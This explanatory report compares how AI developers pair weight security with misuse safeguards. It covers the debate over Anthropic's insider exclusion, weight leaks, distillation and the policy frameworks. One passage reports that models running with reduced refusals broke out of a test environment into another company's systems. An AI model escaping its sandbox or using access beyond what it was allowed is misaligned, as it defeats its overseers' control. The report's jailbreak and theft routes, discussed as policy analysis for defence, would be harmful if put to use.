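Users of the forum LessWrong argued at length about how many people the exclusion covers. Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, noted that Claude runs in many data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic's standard covers corporate espionage teams. Habryka argued that if a senior executive at one of these companies ordered such a team to take the weights, the team would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines and could succeed fairly easily, though at great risk to the company's business and reputation. He concluded that Anthropic was probably violating its policy. He did not think the choice especially reckless, but mainly wanted the policy to mean what it appears to mean.

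Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applies ASL-3 protections in all its deployment environments, with no exceptions for cloud providers. He would not discuss particular partnerships. By Habryka's account, Clinton later added that the May change addressed the concern by excluding sophisticated insiders. The two answers are compatible, but outsiders can't check the claim about protections, and the claim about scope depends on whether an Amazon executive counts as an "insider" at Anthropic.

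Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, thought the exclusion did apply. He pointed to a definition of insider threats from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which seemed to him to cover more than a company's own staff. He also doubted the scenario. He knew of no teams at these companies whose job was to steal from partners, and he did not expect executives to approve such a theft until AI was far more capable. At current AI capabilities, his main concern was individual terrorists and small groups, and he thought security that kept out most opportunistic attackers was enough to contain them. This is the "different attackers" objection again, and it depends on the cloud company keeping whatever it steals to itself.

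Habryka replied that nobody he had discussed the policy with outside Anthropic read "insider" this way. As he understood it, the broad reading covered some 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas he and others had expected 50 to 100. He estimated about a 50% chance that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of the theft, and about a 6% chance that any of them would judge an attempt worth the risk within a year. These are one person's guesses, and he offered no record of such a theft.

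Karnofsky then narrowed his reading. He said he had taken sophisticated insiders to mean people with authorised access to the weights, and did not believe that thousands of people at partner companies had it. He was not sure why the policy referred instead to access to "systems that process model weights". Habryka replied that if the exclusion covers only people with authorised access, it does not cover most cloud executives and data-centre staff, so Anthropic has to be able to stop them. Karnofsky guessed that it would be quite difficult for them to get the weights out, but said he wasn't confident. The two never agreed on whether Anthropic was in compliance, though Karnofsky said he would push for clearer wording.

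Habryka seems to have the stronger argument about the wording. The policy applies its insider footnote to "internal employees", and few readers would expect that phrase to include another company's management. Whether there was a violation depends on what protections Anthropic has on its partners' machines, which neither side could show publicly. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic again excluded sophisticated insiders and state-backed attackers from its claim that most attackers would find the weights difficult to steal.

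### Why a state might steal what it can jailbreak

A state with skilled staff and a large budget can probably find jailbreaks, or use the hosted model for harmful work that its safeguards don't detect. It might still steal the weights.

Secrecy is an obvious reason for a spy agency to want its own copy of a model. Anthropic's threat report includes a Russian espionage operation, labelled GTG-20006, whose AI-assisted workflow rebuilt and redeployed its hacking tools whenever security products detected them. An agency that runs its own copy sends the developer no requests to investigate, so it doesn't reveal its targets, its methods or the questions it can't answer for itself.

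A state can also train a stolen copy further, including on secret documents that no agency would upload to a foreign company. Banerjee lists mass surveillance and weapons development among the uses for a stolen model without its safeguards. Mass surveillance involves processing large amounts of data, and the holder of a copy can run it as much as their hardware allows.

The strongest motive for stealing weights may be AI research. A developer often has a better internal model than the one it sells, and jailbreaking the product doesn't give an attacker access to it. Banerjee imagines a laboratory with an unreleased model that makes its AI research five times as fast. A lagging country that stole this model could speed up its own research by a similar amount. He thinks a stolen model that didn't speed up research would be much less valuable, and that an attacker skilled enough to steal the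 weights would probably have stolen many of the research secrets too.

For all these purposes, weight security is the barrier a state has to overcome, and making the product harder to jailbreak would not make the state less interested in the weights. Weight security is therefore useful even when jailbreaks are easy, which contradicts the strong form of the weakest-link argument. But a developer at SL3 cannot claim this benefit against a state that has targeted it.

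### The thief has to keep the copy

The "different attackers" objection depends on sorting people by what they could steal themselves. It holds only while the thief doesn't share the stolen weights. Once someone publishes them, a lone extremist who could never break into a laboratory can download them.

Some thieves would have good reasons to keep stolen weights private. Banerjee thinks that states would probably not publish them, because it would hurt them diplomatically if others learned of the theft. The developer could also prove that a public copy was its own, for instance by having trained the model to react to a secret passphrase. Hacktivists who believe that all models should be open would want to publish the weights, though Banerjee considers it very unlikely that they could get them. Criminals would want to sell the weights, and an insider might publish or sell them.

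This condition also determines how much the size of Anthropic's exclusion matters. In the invented example, having 3,000 insiders instead of 100 hardly affected the risk, because each took a copy only for personal use. If each instead had a one in 10,000 chance per year of stealing the weights and publishing them, the chance of a public leak within a year would be about 1% with 100 insiders and 26% with 3,000. A single leak could give the model to the same two million people as the jailbreak.

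## Trace how a theft by one attacker reaches others

In August 2025, Stein-Perlman wrote in a footnote to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* that sophisticated attackers might steal weights that extremists couldn't steal themselves, and that the weights could then spread widely through sale, publication or insecure storage. He added that the companies "avoid discussing this possibility". A developer's claim that its security keeps weights away from extremists is incomplete unless it also covers thieves from whom extremists might get the weights.

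### How a stolen copy spreads

Publishing stolen weights spreads them to the most people. Selling them reaches only those who can pay, but the seller keeps a copy and each buyer can resell. A state might give a copy to an allied government or to a hacking group that works for it. Someone can also steal the weights from the thief. The developer's security cannot prevent this second theft, because the copy is on the thief's computers, and a criminal group that can breach SL3 defences may have weaker defences itself.

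The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that thieves would not face the reputational, legal and commercial pressures that encourage AI companies to deploy models safely. But they may have selfish reasons to keep a copy private. A state that publishes stolen weights gives them to its rivals. Selling them has a similar drawback if, as Banerjee assumes, the only interested countries would be those competing to build the most advanced AI. Exposure would also have diplomatic consequences, and Banerjee suggests that developers would tighten their security after a known theft. The thief might therefore get only one chance, though he says he wouldn't be surprised if there were many. A state that hopes to steal the next model too therefore has reason to keep the first theft secret.

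These are reasons not to share a copy on purpose, but they don't prevent carelessness. They probably also weaken with time. Once the developer has released a better model, an old copy gives its holder little advantage over rivals, so the holder has less reason to guard it, even though it can help just as much as before with a known biological weapon.

The risk also grows with the number of holders. As an invented example, suppose three state services each have a copy, and each has a 5% chance per year of losing it to someone who publishes it. If these chances are independent, the chance that a copy has become public is about 14% after one year and 54% after five.

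### One public copy changes the price for everyone

In the invented population of 1,000 small groups, 50 criminal groups and 3 state services, suppose a jailbreak costs $3 million and stealing the weights costs $5 million. Only the state services can afford either. One of them steals the weights. Once someone has removed the model's refusals, running a copy costs $5,000. Who else gets access depends on what happens to the copy.

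| What happens to the stolen copy | Cost of access through it | Small groups with access | Criminal groups with access | State services with access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The thief keeps it secure | None available | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| The thief gives it to one allied criminal group | $5,000, for that group only | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| The thief sells it to anyone for $1m | $1,005,000 | 0 | 50 | 3 |
| The thief stores it where a break-in costs $500,000 | $505,000 | 0 | 50 | 3 |
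| Someone publishes it | $5,000 | 1,000 | 50 | 3 |

Once the stolen weights are published, all 1,000 small groups can afford access, even if a jailbreak would cost $2 billion. The developer's classifiers no longer prevent anyone from using that model's abilities.

Before the leak, the classifiers were shutting out 1,050 groups that could all have afforded a $10,000 jailbreak. If there is a 10% chance that a copy becomes public while the model is still dangerous, the expected number shut out falls to 945. Better weight security that cuts this chance to 2% raises the expected number to 1,029. Nearly all of the 84 additional groups kept out could not have stolen the weights themselves. If a jailbreak costs only $10,000, the same security improvement keeps out no one, because every group can already get access through the jailbreak.

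Because stolen weights can spread, the two defences depend on each other even for attackers who can use only one route directly. The dependence is proportional to the chance of spread, so imperfect weight security reduces the value of good classifiers without making them worthless. The loss would be more abrupt than the averages suggest, since the developer would keep out either 1,050 groups or none, depending on whether the weights spread.

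This changes which thieves weight security has to stop. Stein-Perlman thinks SL3 is appropriate for 2025 models because criminals might steal the weights and publish them or otherwise let them spread, but that real assurance would require SL5. He doesn't think even a safety-focused company should implement SL5 alone, partly because less careful competitors would rush it. A developer at SL3 relies on any state that steals its weights to keep the copy private and secure. In 2025, Anthropic left such states out of its standard on the grounds that the model would add little to the harm they can do. That reason does not address what others could do with a copy that one of those states lost.

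### What happened after earlier leaks

Meta's LLaMA was the first proprietary AI model from a major technology firm to leak to the public, according to Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*. As *Runaway LLaMA* recounts, Meta offered the model on 24 February 2023 to researchers who requested access and agreed to a noncommercial licence. About a week later, a user of the forum 4chan posted a link to the weights. Others soon put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, and Meta filed takedown requests. One user adapted the largest version, with 65 billion weights, to run on a single data-centre chip, and another got a 13-billion-weight version working on a laptop.

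The leak shows how quickly publication can make a model easier to access, though a current frontier model probably needs much more hardware. It is weaker evidence about harm. In a June 2023 letter, which Senator Josh Hawley's office published as *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), two US senators warned that criminals would always be able to use the model. The uses they could cite by then were fake profiles and automated conversations on Tinder, and a Stanford chatbot that its makers withdrew after it gave incorrect and troubling answers. LLaMA was a weak model by later standards, so its leak can't show what would happen after the release of one that could help with a weapon.

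In January 2024, VentureBeat reported, an account called "Miqu Dev" posted a model on Hugging Face, and an anonymous user linked to it on 4chan the same day. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked an old Mistral model. The copy was compressed, which lets a model run on cheaper hardware, and it carried a watermark, a hidden mark that identifies its origin. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* notes that the leaked model beat every language model except GPT-4 on one benchmark. Mensch didn't ask Hugging Face to remove it, and joked that the poster "might consider attribution". The watermark did not deter this employee, though the risk of being traced may deter a state that fears exposure.

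In both cases the developer had given outsiders the weights, and someone with a copy, or access to one, broke the terms. The leaks are therefore good evidence that a single recipient is enough to cause a leak, and that weights spread fast once anyone publishes them. They provide little evidence about whether an attacker who took a risk to steal the weights would give them away.

The Shadow Brokers case comes closer to that question, because it involved secrets that a state wanted to keep. The Shadow Brokers, an unidentified group, appeared in August 2016 with hacking tools from the Equation Group, a spy team widely believed to belong to the US National Security Agency (NSA). Symantec's *Buckeye* reports that they released samples and offered the rest to the highest bidder. They released more over the following months, ending with a large free release in April 2017 that included EternalBlue,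 a tool for breaking into Windows computers.

Other attackers used EternalBlue within weeks. In May, WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded a ransom, spread around the world. The US government attributed it with a "very high level of confidence" to a group working for North Korea (Fortune, 2017). NotPetya followed in June. Russian military intelligence had repurposed EternalBlue for it, according to *NotPetya (2017)* from CCDCOE, a cyber-defence centre accredited by NATO. The shipping company Maersk alone lost $300 million (Axios, *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation*, 2018).

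The NSA's loss of its most sensitive tools is the best precedent for a second theft. If the NSA could lose those, a state that stole model weights could lose the weights too. Microsoft's *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online* (2017) adds that the CIA's stock of software flaws had also turned up on WikiLeaks, and that government exploits had leaked "repeatedly". The case is weaker evidence that leaked abilities reach amateurs, because the two most famous attacks came from groups working for states, though Symantec says that many attackers rushed to use the tools.

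Hacking tools are easier to use than model weights because they are small and work at once, whereas a large model needs expensive hardware and a user who can act on its answers. But a software company can fix the flaw that a hacking tool relies on, while a model's developer can't update a stolen copy. Microsoft released a fix for the flaw behind WannaCry on 14 March 2017, a month before the tool's public release, and WannaCry did its damage on computers whose owners hadn't installed the fix.

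A spy also exposes a hacking tool by using it. Symantec found that Buckeye, a group linked to China, was using a version of one Equation Group tool by March 2016, more than a year before the Shadow Brokers published it. Symantec didn't know how Buckeye got the tool, but thought the group might have rebuilt it from captured network traffic. CERT-EU's *Gothic Panda possibly used DoublePulsar a year before the Shadow Brokers leak* (2019) favoured a similar explanation, but cautioned that no other source had backed up Symantec's report. The holder of stolen weights can run them without sending them to anyone, so using a private copy would not expose the weights in this way. However, someone kept using Buckeye's tools for more than a year after the group seemed to disband. Symantec considered it possible that Buckeye had passed them to an associated group, and a state could secretly share stolen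 weights in the same way.

Nobody has established how likely stolen frontier weights are to spread. Stein-Perlman and Banerjee give reasons but no figures. The precedents can't supply a rate either, because most leaks are discovered only when the material becomes public, so a count would miss thieves who kept their copies to themselves. An assessor can still ask the developer which thieves it can't stop, and check whether the decision would change if the chance of spread were 1%, 10% or 50%.

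### Copying abilities from the answers

Developers commonly use distillation, training one model on another's answers, on their own models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using it on Claude without permission. It counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts: more than 13 million by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot AI and 150,000 by DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic, which was also arguing for tighter controls on chip exports to China, based these attributions largely on its own account records. None of the three laboratories had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the accusations.

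The defences against distillation work on customer traffic. Anthropic lists stricter account verification, classifiers that detect suspicious patterns, and sharing information with other companies. Limits on individual accounts would probably not be enough, since the reported totals average fewer than 700 exchanges per account.

Distillation captures a dangerous ability less completely than theft does. The copier gets only answers that the safeguards let through, so a classifier that blocks help with biological weapons also keeps those answers out of the copier's training data. Anthropic says the campaigns targeted reasoning, tool use and coding. But a model that reasons better may also be more useful for harmful work, and Anthropic thinks the copies are unlikely to keep Claude's safeguards. It warns that the risk multiplies if a laboratory publishes such a model. Moonshot publishes its models'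 weights, including those of Kimi K3. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes K3 as Moonshot's most powerful open-weight model, but does not say that Moonshot trained it on Claude's answers.

### Unauthorised use of a restricted model

Developers sometimes limit a dangerous model to a few chosen customers. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered powerful enough to enable dangerous cyberattacks. Arab News' *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) relays Bloomberg's report that members of a private online forum gained access on the day Anthropic announced the limited release. Fortune (2026) adds that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed where the model was by combining this person's access with details of Anthropic's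 practices that hackers had earlier taken from the start-up Mercor.

The group reportedly used the model regularly, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access when Bloomberg published its story. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that screenshots and a live demonstration supported the account. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's systems.

In these reports, the vetting of users failed. Vetting is a deployment safeguard, but here it depended on a contractor's security. Someone who stole a vetted customer's login could get in the same way. None of the reports describes a jailbreak or a theft of weights, and SL5 protection for the weights wouldn't have helped, because the group never needed a copy. The developer can revoke this kind of access after discovering it, but can't undo a theft of weights. Monitoring matters more here than for an ordinary customer,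 because a restricted model may have fewer safeguards and the developer may rely mainly on knowing who its users are.

### Internal versions without safeguards

Developers keep "helpful-only" versions of their models for testing, which employees might misuse. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* warns that outsiders could also reach one if the company's security is poor. Product classifiers give no protection if the developer doesn't run them on internal traffic. Weight security may stop someone from copying the internal version, but not from using it on the developer's own systems. Preventing that requires separate controls on which employees can query the model and monitoring of their requests.

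OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. The company said the models were running "with reduced cyber refusals for evaluation purposes", as quoted in ITPro's *An 'unprecedented cyber incident'*. The incident shows that a developer can have highly capable models running with weakened safeguards before the public has any access to them, although no outsider had taken control of the models in this case.

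An internal version is also more useful to a thief than the public one, because the developer has already removed its refusals. Outsiders can learn little about how well developers guard these versions. According to Transformer, California's SB 53, the only one of three state AI safety laws that was in force in July 2026, required large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use but set no minimum standard for the measures they take.

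## Read Anthropic's policy for how it pairs the defences

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and had revised it eight times by July 2026. An assessor can check each version for four things: what triggers each defence, which attackers it has to stop, when it has to be ready, and what Anthropic must do if it falls short. These have changed so much that saying Anthropic follows its policy means little without specifying the version.

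### From one safety level to two standards

In version 1.0, an AI Safety Level meant both a class of models and the protections for that class, so a model that reached the next level needed stronger misuse safeguards and stronger weight security. Anthropic promised not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without protections that kept the risk acceptable. One trigger for stronger protections was a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company later decided that this ability, at the level it had first considered, did not require ASL-3 protections.

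Version 2.0 of the policy, from October 2024, separated the defences into a Deployment Standard and a Security Standard. Safety levels now referred only to protections, and each capability threshold specified the standards a model had to meet. Anthropic also clarified which attackers the ASL-3 Security Standard had to stop. It dropped an earlier promise to guard its less capable models against distillation, because those models had no dangerous abilities to copy.

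Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), in force when Claude Opus 4 came out, had four thresholds:

| What the model can do | Deployment Standard | Security Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use CBRN weapons | ASL-3 | ASL-3 |
| Substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme | ASL-4 expected | ASL-4 expected |
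| Do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic | None specified | ASL-3 |
| Dramatically speed up AI progress | None specified | At least ASL-4 |

In Anthropic's policy, the weapons thresholds raised the standards for both misuse safeguards and weight security. The research thresholds raised only the standard for weight security. For these, Anthropic also required or expected a written case about the risks from a model with goals of its own, but it set no deployment standard, even though a reckless competitor could presumably rent an automated researcher more easily than steal one.

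When testing for these thresholds, Anthropic assumed that someone might jailbreak or steal the model, so its testers used versions without refusal training and allowed for improvements a thief might make in the following months. This is sound practice, because testing the model with its safeguards in place would reveal little about what a stolen copy could do.

### What each ASL-3 standard required

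To meet the ASL-3 Deployment Standard, Anthropic had to show that its safeguards would withstand persistent attempts at misuse. It had to map the ways an attacker might misuse the model and build several layers of defence. Its testers had to demonstrate that attackers with realistic resources were "highly unlikely" to consistently get dangerous help. Anthropic also had to find and fix jailbreaks quickly, and to decide in advance what evidence would show that the safeguards were working.

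Anthropic concedes part of the weakest-link argument in a footnote to the testing requirement, where it warns that the tests may be "difficult or impossible" to pass if the weights are released. It was writing about deliberate release, but publishing stolen weights would have the same effect.

The ASL-3 Security Standard required protection against most thieves of model weights, but not against sophisticated insiders or states that target Anthropic specifically. To meet it, Anthropic had to control access to the weights, check the software and hardware it bought, watch for intruders and set traps for them. It also had to plan independent tests by expert hackers. Anthropic expected this work to occupy roughly 5–10% of its employees.

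The two standards had different deadlines. Anthropic had to meet the Deployment Standard before releasing a model that required it, and the Security Standard before training another model at least as capable. Meeting the Security Standard alone was enough for training to continue. This order makes sense because outsiders can steal a model's weights before it is released, when they cannot yet jailbreak it.

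If Anthropic missed either standard, it could use a temporary measure that gave the same assurance. For deployment, it might block answers on a dangerous subject or have a weaker model handle them. For security, it might keep the weights on an isolated network. If no temporary measure was good enough, the consequences differed:

- **Deployment:** Anthropic would withdraw the model and replace it with a less capable one until the safeguards were ready.
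- **Security:** Anthropic would delete the weights, and pause the training of any model at least as capable until it met the standard.

A failure of security therefore had the harsher penalty, which makes sense because theft is irreversible.

This arrangement's weakness was that Anthropic judged each standard separately. It wrote one report on deployment and another on security, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decided whether each was good enough. The approval process included no estimate of the combined risk from both routes. Suppose each standard allowed a given group of attackers a 5% chance of succeeding by the route it covered (the policy contains no such figure). If the routes are independent, a model that only just met both standards would leave the group a nearly 10% chance of succeeding by at least one.

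### The activation for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic activated both standards when it released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, although it had not decided that the model had crossed the weapons threshold. Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic had to treat a model as having crossed a threshold if it couldn't show that the model was safely below it. A developer that waited for proof of danger would risk activating its safeguards too late.

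The deployment half consisted mainly of the classifiers, with exemptions for vetted users, payments to outsiders who reported jailbreaks, and monitoring for new attacks. Anthropic's announcement described more than 100 controls for the security half. One required two people to authorise access to the weights. Another limited how fast data could leave the systems that held them. Because a large model's weights are very large files, this limit makes them harder to remove before someone notices.

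The security and deployment halves both covered less than their names suggest. Anthropic had narrowed the security half eight days earlier by excluding more insiders from its scope, and the classifiers in the deployment half did not run on the contractors' conversations from the start. Version 2.2 allowed weaker safeguards for trusted users only if other controls gave equivalent assurance. Many vendors screened those contractors poorly, which is hard to reconcile with that requirement.

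### One argument for both routes

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, replaced the standards for future models with arguments that a developer should be able to make. Anthropic had come to think it was too rigid to list controls before anyone knew what a future model could do. It kept the term ASL-3 for the protections it already had.

For the less demanding weapons threshold, a developer should make a strong argument that individuals and relatively small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe "via their usage of product surfaces or via theft of model weights". A developer can no longer satisfy this test with separate reports on the two routes, even if both are good. In the invented example, a 5% limit on the combined chance would reject the model that had just met both standards.

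Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, has the same wording. Three of its four thresholds require an argument about both routes:

| What AI systems can do | Whose misuse the argument covers | Weight security it would probably need | Anthropic's own plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Individuals and relatively small teams | Precautions against opportunistic theft | Keep or improve its ASL-3 protections |
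| Replace the scarce experts needed to develop novel weapons | Any threat actors, including well-resourced teams | Roughly RAND SL4 | Extend protections of at least ASL-3 strength to more uses; advise policymakers on detecting and responding to the threats |
| Automate or dramatically speed up research in key fields, starting with AI | Any users, including those backed by top states, and all insiders | Roughly RAND SL4 | Fund ambitious security research; log all critical AI development; improve internal jailbreak testing; publish reports with outside review |

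The fourth threshold concerns sabotage by the AI system itself, and the recommendations for it do not mention theft or misuse by customers.

The table has no row for hacking. In version 2.2, Anthropic had promised only to keep assessing whether models that can automate sophisticated cyberattacks needed stronger protections. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 because of its cyberattack capabilities, but the table doesn't show how the two defences should fit together for this danger.

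The recommendation on known weapons also has a gap. Precautions against opportunistic theft sound much like the old ASL-2 Security Standard, which was meant to thwart "most opportunistic attackers". They might stop a small extremist group, but a criminal syndicate that planned its theft could still get the weights and publish them. The required argument covers harm by small teams through theft, and its wording doesn't limit this to thefts they commit themselves. Read literally, it includes harm by small teams using weights that a more capable thief stole and spread, which precautions against opportunistic theft would do little to prevent. Anthropic intends to go further than its recommendation by keeping its ASL-3 protections.

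For automated research, the argument has to cover users backed by top states. But only SL5 covers a leading state's top-priority operations, and a state might well give top priority to stealing a model that could double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic says the requirement depends on which attackers remain outside a credible industry-wide safety regime, whose members would not have to treat each other as threats to their weights. The security a developer needs would then depend partly on international agreements.

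The wording leaves a developer much room for judgement. "Strong argument" and "significantly more likely" have no numbers attached, and Anthropic acknowledges that two developers might disagree widely about what good risk assessment looks like. The thresholds have also changed. Version 3.0 defined novel weapons as ones with potential for damage "far beyond" past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Version 3.3 lowered the damage threshold to events comparable to COVID-19 or worse, but raised the ability threshold, so the model now has to substitute for world-leading specialists.

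### Why Anthropic will not promise SL4 alone

Anthropic expects to meet its recommendation for known weapons continuously, though it offers no guarantee against attackers who keep adapting. It makes no such forecast for the other two thresholds in the table. It calls the industry-wide recommendations its "north star" but will not commit to following them unilaterally. Under version 2.2, a model that crossed a threshold before Anthropic had the required security could have led to a pause in training or the deletion of weights. Version 3.0 has no such automatic consequence.

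Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. The overall danger from AI depends on several developers, and one company's restraint might increase it. If a careful developer paused to build its protections while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for.

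The argument is more convincing for deployment safeguards than for weight security. Someone whom Anthropic's classifiers stop can try a rival's model of similar ability, so stricter classifiers at one company may prevent little harm. But a state that wants the best model has to steal it from the company that has it. If that company is Anthropic, its rivals' weak security does not help the state. Anthropic would also lose the lead that it is reluctant to give up by pausing. Its own reasoning about competition therefore supports improving weight security even if its rivals do not, unless the improvement would take so long that they overtook it.

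A second reason is that protection against the strongest states may be beyond any one company. When it announced version 3, Anthropic (2026) cited RAND's judgement that SL5 was "currently not possible". This is a good reason not to promise SL5, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic won't commit to the roughly SL4 security its own policy recommends. For that, Anthropic has to rely on the collective action argument.

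Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3, has defended the change and accepted significant responsibility for it. He points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He admits that people could easily have read the policy as a promise to pause alone if necessary, and says Anthropic was responsible for that impression. He had pushed for the change for about a year, partly because he felt some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work. His account makes the change less of a reversal on paper, and suggests that an assessor should have treated the earlier promises as conditional.

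*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes an initial reaction that was "rather negative". It notes that Anthropic had turned SL4 into a recommendation for the industry and dropped its commitment to pause, but stresses that Anthropic was not lowering any protection it already had. Both points matter to an assessor because version 3.0 left existing security unchanged, but Anthropic no longer promised that security would keep up with its models.

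Some commitments to delay survive, but they depend on competitors and apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the automated research threshold:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it must make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risks. It will delay development and deployment until it can do so or no longer believes it has a significant lead.
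- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will match their overall protection, and delay if necessary.

Neither commitment covers the case in between, in which several developers have highly capable models and at least one has weak protections. Theft and misuse seem most likely in that case. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing even in cases the commitments leave out, but an assessor can't check a promise to "strongly consider" something.

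### How Anthropic assesses the pair in practice

Under version 3, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. For each threat, it has to estimate the risk that remains after all protections and discuss whether it has crossed the relevant threshold and, where relevant, whether it is meeting its own recommendations. The February 2026 report has a section comparing Anthropic's protections with those recommendations for each of its two weapons threats. The Risk Report is a better place to look for a joint assessment of the two defences than the separate reports required by version 2.2.

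The August report shows the value of the exercise and one of its limits. In it, Anthropic disclosed the eleven months of contractor conversations without classifiers. The Next Web considered this more serious than the finding that led most of the press coverage, which was that Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". An assessor who read only the policy during those months would have assumed that the classifiers were running. But the report appeared on 14 August and covered events only up to 15 July, a long delay when a theft or a public jailbreak can change the risk in a day.

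Outside checks are still partial. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, noted that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, Anthropic's oversight body, had not used its power to request an external review of the August report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed in November, after METR had seen a private version of the report and other confidential data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. The review covered automated research, so it does not independently confirm that the two defences are adequate against weapons.

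The other document to check is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that Anthropic does not treat as hard commitments. One goal was to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks that at least matched the combined efforts of the hundreds of people in its reward programme. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that Anthropic met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early. The company compared an automated system with the jailbreaks that outsiders had found in its biological weapons classifiers between April and September. The result concerns Anthropic's ability to find jailbreaks, and its product could still have many of them.

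The matching plan for weight security is much harder to grade. Anthropic intends to complete "moonshot" research projects that explore unusual ways of stopping the best-resourced attackers. It could complete them without reaching any particular level of protection, and a failed project might still count as completed. So for the most dangerous threshold, the policy has a measurable goal for misuse safeguards but an exploratory research programme for weight security.

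This difference became more important in November 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the US financial regulator on 10 November that it had met the automated research threshold. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. A document dated 9 November and published with its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, said that this model had probably not met the threshold. The two statements are compatible, but they leave it unclear which promises now apply. The policy calls a *model* highly capable if it crosses the threshold, so Anthropic could have met the threshold as a company without yet having a highly capable model. The commitment for a company in the lead would still apply if such a model were imminent and Anthropic had clear evidence that no competitor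 would soon have one.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the delay was partly to improve safeguards around the weights. Anthropic had moved more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects, fixed over 18,000 internal security issues, and set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

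The delay weakens the claim that a developer can't slow down alone for security, at least for six weeks. Amodei called six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. The delay does not show that Anthropic would wait a year if reaching SL4 took that long. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still describes stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", and proposes legislation instead. In Mathur's summary of the proposal, every frontier developer would have to assess its security risks before starting to train a new model, and a regulator could block the training if the risks were unacceptable. Such a law would apply to the whole industry much the same rule that Anthropic had set for itself in version 2.2, that security must be ready before training continues.

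## Read the other frameworks and the EU code

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required the company to have security in place before training another equally capable model, and misuse safeguards in place before release. Google DeepMind and OpenAI put the two defences in the same order. An assessor can use the same questions about triggers, attackers, timing and shortfalls when reading their frameworks.

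### Google DeepMind sets a security level for each capability

Google DeepMind published version 1.0 of its framework in May 2024 and version 3.1 in April 2026. The framework centers on Critical Capability Levels, the points at which a model without protections could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. A model that reaches one of these levels needs both "security mitigations" against theft and "deployment mitigations" against misuse.

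The security levels in version 3.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) follow RAND's scale. According to a footnote, Google adopts RAND's goals for each level, which specify the attackers to stop, but not RAND's lists of concrete controls. An assessor who reads that a model has "security level 3" can therefore tell which attackers Google is trying to stop, but not which controls it uses.

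Google does not set levels for deployment mitigations. Its staff build safeguards, test them, and write an assessment of the remaining risk, which a governance body must accept before release. If the model reaches a Critical Capability Level, they also need a safety case. Google says this process is more iterative because the right safeguards depend on the capability.

Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) recommends these levels of security:

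| What the model can do | Recommended security | Why Google does not ask for more |
|---|---|---|
| Help actors with low to medium resources cause severe harm with CBRN weapons | SL2+ | Those actors are unlikely to be highly capable thieves |
| Give enough help with high-impact cyberattacks to cause severe harm | SL2+ | Automated defence and social adaptation could limit the damage from a theft |
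| Manipulate people's beliefs and behaviour, causing severe harm | SL2+ | The harm would be slower, and society could defend itself |
| Substantially accelerate AI progress | SL3 | The acceleration would come from whole systems and workflows, so the weights alone matter less |
| Fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI, at similar cost | SL4 | Google accepts the cost, but says the whole field must adopt this level |

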